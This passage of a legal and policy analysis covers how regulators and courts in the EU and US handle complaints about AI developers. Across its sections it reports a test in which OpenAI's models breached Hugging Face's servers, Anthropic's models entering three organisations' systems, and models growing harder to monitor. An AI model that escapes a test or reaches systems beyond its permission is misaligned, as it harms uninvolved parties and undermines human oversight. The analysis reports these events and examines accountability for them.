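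A Commission official said that both companies had told Brussels about their incidents before the public learned of them. OpenAI's announcement had prompted Anthropic to review its own test records, without any regulator having to intervene. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations, the first in April.

By late July, Hugging Face had released a detailed report on the breach and OpenAI had released seven bullet points, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). OpenAI explained more at the August conference. But Hugging Face could describe only what had happened on its own servers, so the public had to trust OpenAI to explain what went wrong in the test. According to Küsters, a company's willingness to disclose is a weak foundation for a security regime.

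### Whether the AI Act covers a test that escapes

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until the developer puts the model on the market or into service. This made the breach an unclear case in the New York Times report that Uuk cites. The exemption spares researchers from following product rules for something they have not released. However, Küsters points out that developers also run their most demanding safety tests before release.

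Küsters concludes that the breach probably fell outside the duty to report. In October, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, though they warn that developers may not have to report future incidents.

The disagreement is partly about which models matter. Küsters bases his argument on an unreleased model. TechTimes reports that the test involved both an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, argues that OpenAI had to secure Sol and report serious incidents because Sol was a released product available in Europe. If that is right, the duty may have depended on which models OpenAI happened to include in the test. If OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model, Hugging Face could have suffered the same damage without the law clearly requiring a report.

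Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines that as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not describe an accidental escape well. A more promising argument, made by an analyst called Farrell in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, is that the duties on systemic risk apply throughout a model's life, even before training is complete, if the developer plans to release it in the EU. This reading would cover many tests of future products, but it would not clearly cover a model that a developer intends to keep for its own use.

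The breach happened in July, when the duties already applied but the AI Office could not yet enforce them. TechTimes assumes the office can now act on earlier breaches, but a company facing a fine would surely dispute that in court.

Küsters wants the Commission to use the Code of Practice, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to settle how developers should report incidents that occur during testing. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test and commercial flights. The comparison is apt because Hugging Face, like people living under a test flight's path, had not agreed to take part.

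### What the Commission asked afterwards

In early October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their systems' cyberattacks. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, the AI Office had found that the documents the companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient. The topics Virkkunen listed in October largely match those from August, so these reports may partly describe the same requests.

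Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, noted that lawyers were still disputing whether the Act covered the incidents. Without waiting for that dispute to be settled, the Commission had by late November asked both companies for more information, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

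Most of these questions can be useful even if Article 2(8) exempts the tests. A developer's current security practices also protect the models it has already released, which the Act plainly covers. OpenAI would find it hard to refuse to answer questions about those practices on the ground that the breach began in a laboratory. The Commission can learn a good deal about the incident without first establishing that the exemption does not apply, though it would find it harder to impose a fine for the breach itself.

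Hugging Face has no formal part in this exchange and no right under the Act to see the answers or comment on them. From April 2027, by contrast, someone with a cross-border GDPR complaint will be able to comment on an authority's preliminary findings.

### Forty people in Brussels

Stan put the AI Office's safety unit at 36 people in July 2026, and the New York Times put it at about 40 in September. TechTimes reported that the whole office had about 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team.

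Ireland's data protection authority has about twice as many staff, but it handles thousands of new cases a year. The AI Office's safety team watches a few dozen developers at most, and only some of them make models with systemic risk. The difficulty of each case is therefore a bigger problem for the team than the number of cases. The office needs people who can test, for example, a developer's claim that a model cannot help with a major cyberattack, and the developers are trying to hire the same people.

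The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. They would strengthen the office's work on regulation and compliance, so it is unclear how many would go to people who test models. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and the Commission can bring in independent experts to evaluate a model.

### Brussels compared with Dublin

A single authority in Brussels avoids some of the problems with Ireland's role under the GDPR. The Commission is responsible for a general-purpose model wherever its developer is based, so a company cannot move its case to another country by opening an office there, as OpenAI was able to do with the Italian fine through its Dublin subsidiary. The AI Office also does not have to send a draft to 26 other authorities before it decides. It sent its first requests within three weeks, whereas noyb's first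 complaint about ChatGPT took months to reach the right unit in Dublin.

The GDPR, however, has a safeguard that the rules on models lack. When Ireland proposed mild outcomes for large companies, the European Data Protection Board could overrule it, and often did. The AI Board can advise the Commission but cannot order it to impose a heavier fine or open an investigation, and no other regulator can correct the AI Office if it is too lenient with a developer.

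The office is also less independent than a data protection authority, which by law takes no instructions from its government. It belongs to the Commission, which negotiates trade with the United States and wants European companies to adopt more AI. Critics suspected Ireland of being reluctant to offend companies that employ many people there. The Commission is more likely to face pressure from Washington. Donald Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax", and his administration opposes international AI rules. According to the New York Times, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided by September whether to tighten regulation, given the economic and political harm it might do to Europe.

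The AI Office has questioned two of America's most important AI companies despite this pressure. But a request for information is the easiest step it can take, and it gives neither company much reason to complain to Washington. An order to withdraw a model would better test the office's independence.

### The dispute over enforcement

The Commission argues that it has acted quickly and is prepared to go further. In October, Virkkunen said that AI must remain "under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission would take all necessary steps to make companies follow the Act. Officials see developers' own monitoring as the first safeguard, with the Commission's enforcement powers reserved for cases in which it fails. They said in July that developers should have tools to watch their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High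 Risk AI Systems* (2026). Virkkunen has also argued that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to recur, which is why the EU is seeking agreements through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

After the breach of Hugging Face, Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, accused the Commission of failing to keep up with AI. He said that its working methods did not suit such a fast-moving field and that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. He also complained that the Commission had neglected liability, meaning rules on who pays when AI causes damage.

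Voss made these remarks within about two months of the office gaining its powers, too early to judge the outcome of any investigation. His point about liability holds however fast the office works, because any fine against OpenAI under the AI Act would go to the EU budget and would not compensate Hugging Face.

In November 2026, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders together with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they asked the Commission to follow up its information requests with its full range of powers, from evaluating models to fining developers and removing models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and argued that the EU should therefore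 be able to verify developers' claims, for instance about how much computing power they used and what their evaluations found.

The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, so a developer that understated the computing power it used could escape Article 55, and the office might never ask it about safety. Officials could compare the declared figure with the size of the company's data centres and its electricity use. They could also rerun some of the developer's evaluations to see whether the results match, since the Act allows the Commission to demand access to a model.

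Neither check would have revealed the breach of Hugging Face in time. OpenAI did not know what its models were doing, so even an honest declaration would have been wrong. To catch a problem like that, the office would have to examine how well a developer monitors its models while they are running, including unreleased ones. The pre-release exemption makes it uncertain whether the office has the right to do this.

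## Court action when authorities do not act

An authority can also leave a complaint unanswered even when it has all the powers it needs. Under the GDPR, the complainant can then take the authority to court. The AI Act gives complainants no such right, so they have to rely on more general remedies or sue the company.

### Suing a data protection authority

Article 78 of the GDPR lets people take a data protection authority to court in two situations. They can challenge a binding decision that concerns them, such as the rejection of their complaint. They can also sue if the authority does not handle their complaint or gives them no news of it for three months. In both cases they must sue in the authority's own country, so an Austrian waiting for the Irish authority to act must go to an Irish court.

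Some authorities, especially in Germany, used to treat a complaint as a kind of petition. They believed they had to read it and reply, but that a judge could not check whether the reply was right. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this view in December 2023, in two cases about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had copied entries from the public insolvency register and kept them after the register had deleted them. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse dismissed a complaint about this and, according to noyb's *CJEU landmark rulings on “credit ranking” and review of DPAs*, argued that a court could not review its decision on the merits. The Court of Justice held that a complaint is not a petition and that national courts must review an authority's binding decisions in full, as European Law Blog (2024) explains.

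Even when a court reviews an authority's decision in full, it does not choose the sanction. Authorities keep broad discretion over how to respond to a breach, as Taylor Wessing (2023) points out and the Court of Justice confirmed in *Land Hessen* in September 2024. An employee of a German savings bank had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on. The authority found a breach but took no action against the bank, although the customer wanted a fine. The Court held that an authority need not use its corrective powers if the company has already ended the breach and made sure it will not happen again.

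A complainant can therefore make an authority examine her case properly but usually can't make it punish anyone. If a bank switched off a biased scoring tool as soon as it learned of the problem, the authority could probably close the case without a fine, even if the tool had already turned down thousands of people.

### The German lawsuits

In August 2021, noyb complained about two German news sites, t-online.de and faz.net, which made visitors either accept tracking or pay for a subscription. According to noyb's *Years of inactivity in “Pay or OK” cases* (2025), the authority in North Rhine-Westphalia confirmed receiving the complaint about t-online. More than a year later, it told noyb that it had seen the complaint on noyb's website but had never received it, so noyb sent back the authority's own confirmation.

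noyb's *C050 t-online* reports that in November 2024 the authority said the site had improved and asked whether noyb still wanted a formal decision. noyb said yes the same day. Six months later, it received a 12-page decision in which the authority said it could not decide yet.

The Hessian authority did not decide the other complaint either. It said that the case was complex and that new guidelines might be coming. The European Data Protection Board was working on guidelines, but the authority in Lower Saxony had decided a similar case in 2023 without them.

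On 17 June 2025 the complainant sued both authorities, in Düsseldorf and Wiesbaden. noyb still listed both lawsuits as pending in its annual report of August 2026, five years after the original complaints. Delays in court can make the right to sue a slow authority less useful.

### The ruling against Ireland

A second case shows that a court victory may change little for the complainant. When the Board overruled Ireland on Meta's personalised advertising in December 2022, it also told the Irish authority to investigate Meta's use of sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation, which the authority had left out. The Irish authority sued the Board, arguing that it had overstepped its powers. In January 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed the case and ordered the authority to pay the Board's costs, as reported in The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog’s case against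 EU data board* (2025). If the Board disagrees with a national authority's investigation, it may require a new one.

The ruling came almost seven years after the complaints of May 2018. The law firm DAC Beachcroft said noyb's complaint was "no further advanced than it was in 2018", at least on sensitive data. Duball's *Court upholds EDPB's authority after challenge from Ireland's DPC* reports that Max Schrems expected the new investigation to start from scratch and take years.

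### What a complainant can do under the AI Act

The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 78 of the GDPR. A company can challenge a fine in court, but complainants have no express right to go to court when an authority does not impose one. They have three possible substitutes for that right.

#### National administrative law

If a national market surveillance authority ignores a complaint, the complainant can use her country's ordinary law on public authorities. In Germany, for example, someone can generally sue an authority that has not acted on an application within three months. But she must show that the authority may have violated one of her own rights. The authority would reply that Article 85 only obliges it to take her complaint into account, and that it supervises products for the benefit of the public as a whole.

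A rejected job applicant who wants a court to make an authority enforce the AI Act may find her best argument in a case about air pollution. Dieter Janecek lived on a busy ring road in Munich, where pollution exceeded EU limits, and asked the courts to make the authorities draw up an action plan. In 2008 the Court of Justice held that people directly affected must be able to demand such a plan, because the rules protected their health. The applicant could argue that the AI Act's rules on bias likewise protect her fundamental rights.

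The comparison is limited because the air pollution rules clearly required a plan, whereas the AI Act lets the authority choose which products to check. She has a better chance of forcing the authority to reply than of forcing it to investigate. EU product safety law does require authorities to have procedures for following up complaints, which would help her if her country had none. If a system processes her data, it is safer to file a GDPR complaint as well, because Article 78 then applies to at least that part of her case.

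#### An action against the Commission

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so national courts cannot order it to act. Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU allows an action before the EU courts when an institution fails to act. The complainant must first formally call on the Commission to act. If the Commission does not state its position within two months, the complainant has another two months to sue.

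Such an action would fail for most complainants. A private person can sue only if the institution should have addressed a binding act to her, and the AI Act does not oblige the AI Office to send her a decision. Even if she met that condition, the Commission could usually end the case by writing to say that it did not intend to act.

Downstream providers and member states might have a better chance in court. In competition law, the Commission must give a complainant reasons if it rejects her complaint, and she can challenge them in court. A downstream provider could argue that its formal right to complain about a model entitles it to the same treatment. A member state can sue even if the missing act would not have been addressed to it. If a national authority asked the AI Office to assess a system and the four-month deadline passed without a reply, its government could therefore sue, though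 few governments would want to take the Commission to court over a single system.

BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) suggests that missed deadlines are a real possibility. BEUC, which represents more than 40 consumer organisations, supported a stronger AI Office but warned that it would become a bottleneck without enough staff and money.

#### The European Ombudsman

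The Ombudsman is much easier to go to. Any EU citizen or resident can complain free of charge about maladministration by an EU institution, even if they are not personally affected, as long as they have contacted the institution first.

The inquiry into the AI Act's Code of Practice began with a complaint by Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament. The Act requires developers to keep information on a model's energy consumption up to date, but the code exempts them in some cases where the data is missing. Lagodinsky argued that this exemption made a binding duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

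The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened the inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*), almost four months after the press reported the complaint. She listed it among three ongoing AI inquiries in The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. If the inquiry succeeds, the Commission may have to explain how a voluntary code can relax the law, which no complaint to the AI Office could have made it do.

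The European Ombudsman reports that institutions accept 89% of the solutions she proposes during inquiries and 78% of the suggestions she makes at the end. These rates are a poor guide to disputes in which the Commission's own interests are at stake. When she recommended that the Commission consider publishing a report by X on the risks of its platform, it refused, arguing that publication could harm both X's business and the Commission's investigation of the company. She found maladministration, but MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026) notes that her findings are not binding.

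### Representative actions

Organisations can bypass the authorities by suing the company directly. Under the Representative Actions Directive of 2020, an approved non-profit, called a qualified entity, can bring a case for many consumers at once. To sue in another member state, it must have publicly worked to protect consumers for at least a year, be solvent, disclose how it is funded, and be independent of anyone with a financial interest in the case. Countries can set their own criteria for organisations that sue only at home. noyb has been approved in Austria and Ireland since 2024.

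A qualified entity can ask for two things:

- An injunction makes the company stop a practice. The organisation needs no mandate from consumers and does not have to prove that anyone lost money or that the company was at fault.
- Redress gives consumers compensation, a repair, a refund or a similar remedy. Each country decides whether its residents must sign up or are included unless they opt out, but people who live elsewhere must always sign up.

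The second option fills a gap in Austria, where data protection law let non-profits represent people before the authority but not claim damages on their behalf, even with a mandate (*Applied country report Austria 2024* (2024)).

The loser normally pays the winner's costs, so the organisation needs money before it files. Countries may allow outside investors to fund a redress case, but an investor must not steer it against consumers' interests or fund a case against a competitor. Organisations can also charge participants a modest fee.

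Austria's early cases, listed by verbraucherrecht.at (2026), had mixed results. The Supreme Court ruled a suit over health insurance premiums inadmissible after 18 months. Another suit, brought under the Digital Services Act, accused Whaleco, the Irish company behind the shopping platform Temu, of using opaque recommendation systems and protecting minors poorly. The parties settled in March 2026, nine months after the filing. A settlement sets no precedent, but this case ended far sooner than most cross-border complaints do.

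#### How the AI Act fits in

The directive applies only to breaches of the EU laws listed in its annex. Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to that list, with effect from 2 August 2026. A consumer organisation can now ask a court to stop a company from using a banned practice or from hiding that a customer is talking to a chatbot. It can't sue over the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027.

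Evidence will be a problem even then. BEUC opposed the Commission's plan to abolish the register of providers that exempt themselves from the high-risk rules, partly because organisations would need it to prepare these lawsuits. The register remains, but without the providers' reasons for exempting themselves.

The directive also protects only consumers, meaning people who act outside their trade or profession. That includes a customer denied a loan for a new kitchen by a bank's software, but probably not a job applicant. Job applicants are one of the most important groups affected by high-risk AI, and they may have to sue individually or, where national law allows it, through a trade union.

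The annex lists the whole AI Act, including the duties of general-purpose model developers. A consumer organisation could therefore try to sue a developer that had skipped a risk assessment, although it has no right to complain to the AI Office about the same failure. The developer would answer that only the Commission may enforce those duties. It could also argue that the missing assessment has not harmed any consumer, but that argument is weaker because the directive also covers breaches that may harm consumers in future. No court appears to have decided the point, and testing it would be a considerable risk for a consumer group with a small budget.

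### The case against CRIF

noyb chose the credit agency CRIF for its first representative action. According to noyb's *Secret scoring join CRIF class action now*, the company holds the names, birth dates and addresses of almost all adults in Austria and gives people a score between 250 and 700. For about 90% of them it has no financial information, so it bases the score on age, gender and address. Banks, phone companies and energy suppliers use the scores. CRIF argues that it has a legitimate interest in the data and that its scores do not decide who gets a contract.

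noyb filed for an injunction at the Commercial Court in Vienna on 9 June 2026. A claim for damages is to follow, and each person must sign up for it. noyb hopes for about €500 per person. It covers the costs itself and will deduct a fee of €39 from the compensation, but only if it wins. If 10,000 people joined and won, they would receive €5 million and noyb €390,000, or less than a third of what it spent in 2025. The injunction case also stops the limitation period, so that people do not lose their claims while they wait.

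The Austrian Supreme Court strengthened noyb's position before the first hearing. In separate cases brought by a Viennese lawyer, it held that a credit agency may not collect data that an address publisher processes for marketing, as noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026) reports. After a complaint in March 2021, noyb had already won on this point before the data protection authority and an administrative court, but it says that CRIF and the address publisher refused to comply. The ruling settles much of the argument about legality, but not how much harm each person suffered.

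In November 2026, noyb still listed the damages claim as a planned action. It expects the first court dispute to be over whether the claim is admissible, possibly through several levels of court.

### Why €200 billion is a ceiling

noyb has made a much larger calculation for Meta's use of posts to train AI. If each of Meta's roughly 400 million monthly users in Europe had suffered harm worth €500, the total would be €200 billion. That is the most Meta could owe at €500 each, and several things would have to go right for noyb before Meta owed even a small part of it.

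A court would first have to find the training unlawful. Users would then have to join, and most people do not join lawsuits. They would also have to prove harm. The Court of Justice has held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. Losing control of one's data can count as harm, even if slight, but the claimant must show that she suffered it.

Courts might also award less than €500. In a 2024 case about data that strangers had collected from Facebook profiles, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that €100 could be enough for a mere loss of control over personal data. The table shows what Meta would owe at each amount.

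| Share of 400 million users who join and win | At €100 each | At €500 each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €40 billion | €200 billion |
| 10% | €4 billion | €20 billion |
| 1% | €400 million | €2 billion |
| 0.1% | €40 million | €200 million |

Some German courts have awarded more. Legal Funding Journal, quoting the claimants' side, reports awards of up to €5,000 in privacy cases against Meta, but those rulings were not final. The amount per person is therefore less certain than the number of users, and a few high awards to people who sued individually are a poor guide to what millions of users who took no action themselves would get.

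By November 2026 noyb had not filed any representative action against Meta. Its list showed a planned injunction over AI training but no claim for damages. The €200 billion figure is useful mainly as a threat, since even a 1% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of €2 billion.

### The Cologne ruling

The consumer association for the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia has already sought an urgent injunction to stop the training, but the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused it on 23 May 2025, four days before Meta began.

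After a summary review, the court found that Meta probably had a legitimate interest in using the posts. Training a model takes large amounts of data, and the judges saw no less intrusive method that would work as well. Meta was using only public posts, had told users in advance, and let them object or make their posts private. The court also rejected an argument under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, which restricts combining personal data from different services. It reasoned that Meta was not linking data about the same person across Facebook and Instagram.

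This ruling was provisional, and a full trial could end differently. One point in its reasoning is open to question. The judges noted that the Irish authority shared their assessment and had announced no action against Meta, but the authority says it has neither approved the training nor found it compliant. If courts take an authority's inaction as a sign that a practice is lawful, a stalled complaint can also weaken a lawsuit.

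The case does show that a court can act quickly. The association got the court's decision before the training started, while some of noyb's complaints about the same plan were still pending more than two years after noyb filed them.

### What harm a claimant must prove

An injunction protects people from future harm. Someone who wants compensation for past harm must choose a legal basis for the claim, and each covers different kinds of harm.

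| Legal basis | What the claimant must prove | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 82 | A breach, harm, and a causal link between them | Financial loss, distress, loss of control over data |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | A defect, harm, and a causal link between them | Death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or data |
| National liability law | Usually fault, harm, and a causal link between them | Varies by country |

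The AI Act contains no right to compensation. *AI and Personal Data Regulation* (Picart-Cartron, 2026) explains that liability for AI as a product falls under the Product Liability Directive, so the claimant must show that the system was defective. But a breach of the GDPR can support a claim even if the software worked as its maker intended.

Member states must bring the revised directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the market after that date and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

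The court must also presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A breach of the AI Act could therefore decide a product liability case. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

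These rules could help the family of a teenager who harmed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to, but they do little for most of the people in the complaints about AI so far. The directive does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses on their own, so a rejected job applicant has no claim under it. Arve Hjalmar Holmen could claim only if ChatGPT's murder story had caused him a medically recognised illness. Hugging Face could not claim for the attack on its servers, because the directive compensates only individuals.

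In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law for some of these cases, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output or failure to act. National law would have determined which harms counted, so the directive could have covered discrimination. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

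Without it, a rejected applicant must rely on existing equality law, which shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, but those facts are hard to find. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of Galina Meister, an engineer in Germany whom a company had twice turned down for the same job without an interview. The court held that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, or on what criteria, although a court could take the company's silence into account. An applicant rejected by software may well know even less about her competitors than Meister did.

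## Complaints and lawsuits in the United States

In an American discrimination lawsuit, Galina Meister could have demanded the company's records on the other applicants before trial. This process, called discovery, makes suing much more attractive in the United States than in Europe. A complaint to an American regulator, by contrast, gives the complainant even fewer rights than one under the AI Act.

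### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law across most of the American economy. Anyone, victim or not, may report a company to it through a web form or a long legal petition. The agency stores the reports in a database that other law enforcement agencies can search, but it does not settle individual disputes. No law requires it to investigate, reply or give reasons, and complainants normally cannot sue it for doing nothing. It also keeps most investigations confidential, so complainants may never learn whether their reports led to one.

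The FTC's main power comes from a ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices that predates AI by decades. A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the benefits. A developer that advertises safety tests it never ran could therefore be acting deceptively even if nobody has been harmed.

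The FTC's penalties are weaker than its broad power suggests. For a first breach, the agency can usually obtain an order but not a fine, and the company faces fines only if it violates that order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ruled that the FTC could not recover consumers' money under the legal provision it had most often used to do so.

On 30 March 2023, soon after ChatGPT's launch, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI, stop further commercial releases of its GPT models and require independent assessments. The group called GPT-4 biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety. In July the press published a 20-page demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The agency asked about false statements that ChatGPT had made about real people, and about the fault in March that had led to Italy's temporary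 ban on ChatGPT.

The complaint may have contributed to this investigation, but the FTC did not credit it in the demand, and the fault was public knowledge anyway. The FTC did not stop any release, and in the next two years it announced no finding against OpenAI. In July 2025 the Trump administration ordered a review of the FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation.

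### The inquiries of 2025 and 2026

The FTC's next inquiry concerned chatbots that act as companions. In September 2025 it demanded information from seven companies about the chatbots' effects on children and teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). The commissioners approved the inquiry unanimously (Mintz, 2025). They used a power to study markets that does not require them to suspect anyone of breaking the law. Such studies usually end in a report and can take years (Insurance Journal, 2025).

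Advocacy groups had complained to the FTC that year about the companion app Replika and chatbots posing as therapists. But a lawsuit filed against OpenAI a month earlier had attracted far more attention. According to Claims Journal (2025), the parents of a Californian student alleged that ChatGPT had helped their son plan his suicide. The complaints, news coverage and lawsuit all gave the FTC reason to act, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

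The 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic is different because the FTC can use what it finds to sue them. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 14 October the agency sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* quotes the agency's confirmation and reports that the investigation began in the summer. Twelve days after demanding the documents, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies, which it did not name.

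Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, found that the FTC's investigation began before 21 July, when OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach of Hugging Face. This timing does not fit the explanation that the breach prompted the investigation. No one has publicly named a complaint as the cause either. The later incidents probably widened the investigation, since the FTC asked for documents about incidents of that kind.

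Politics plays some part in the FTC's enforcement. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that in October ordered AI companies to report incidents immediately. He has accused AI firms of trying to frighten Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Anthropic warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, thinks the FTC's demand for testimony appears to confirm this. The evidence is thin, because OpenAI received an equally long demand for documents on the same day. Still, it would help complainants who want the FTC to act on AI to consider its chair's existing interests.

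### Who enforces SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York have passed laws aimed at the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this approach as trusting companies to choose their safety practices while letting government bodies check their claims.

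Only the attorney general, the state's elected chief lawyer, can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, is similar. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator oversees them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

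Neither law lets a member of the public sue a developer for breaking its safety rules, partly for political reasons. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how SB 53 lost its liability provisions and had its fines reduced after lobbying by the technology industry. Another reason is practical. A missing risk assessment harms no identifiable person, so it would be hard to decide who should be allowed to sue.

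California's *SB 53* requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from anyone, but it defines those incidents narrowly. A loss of control, for instance, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to Mission Local, a state official told a hearing in August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that later that month OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed.

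The incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot use them to check a developer's account. From January 2027 the state must publish an annual summary that does not name companies. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic means of verification, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

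SB 53 gives whistleblowers a right to sue. Employers may not punish covered employees for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports. These protections give an engineer in San Francisco some of the cover that the AI Office's whistleblower tool cannot provide.

The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protection is that it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments introduced this restriction, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). A salesperson who overhears that the company skipped a test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a breach of the law but not those who report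 a danger that is legal. Even a covered employee can win only an injunction and lawyers' fees under SB 53, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). New York's RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protection, but the state's labour law already covers employees, former employees and contractors who report a breach of the law or a substantial danger to the public.

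### The Midas Project's allegations

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. The small non-profit, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

Its argument relied on OpenAI's published documents. If a model posed a high cybersecurity risk, the company's safety framework called for special safeguards to stop it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had put in that category, but the model's safety report did not show that OpenAI had applied those safeguards.

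OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the company conceded the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company also said it had no definitive test for such autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project answered that a company should clarify its rules before a release, not in the report that accompanies it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

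In September the Midas Project made a second, simpler allegation. In May OpenAI had published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it uses to comply with SB 53. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The reports on its next three releases, including GPT-6 Astra, gave no tiers.

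OpenAI said it was confident that it complied and that its older safety framework remained the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project objected that the older framework does not assess loss of control. The second allegation is harder to answer than the first because it does not depend on interpreting an ambiguous clause. Still, OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. That would probably not be enough, since SB 53 also requires developers to publish summaries of their assessments.

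The method works because SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties. On the day a model is released, an outsider can compare the company's framework with its report on the model and look for anything missing, without a victim, an inside source or access to the model. The European researcher who noticed that a safety report contained nothing about loss of control could make the same kind of comparison under the EU's Code of Practice. Neither California nor the EU gives outsiders a right to an answer.

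The method works less well against developers that make few or vague promises, because they have less to breach and outsiders have less to compare with their conduct. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies are free to choose their own rules and need only follow them. If allegations like his led to penalties, lawyers would probably advise developers to write shorter frameworks.

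### California's lawsuit over the breach

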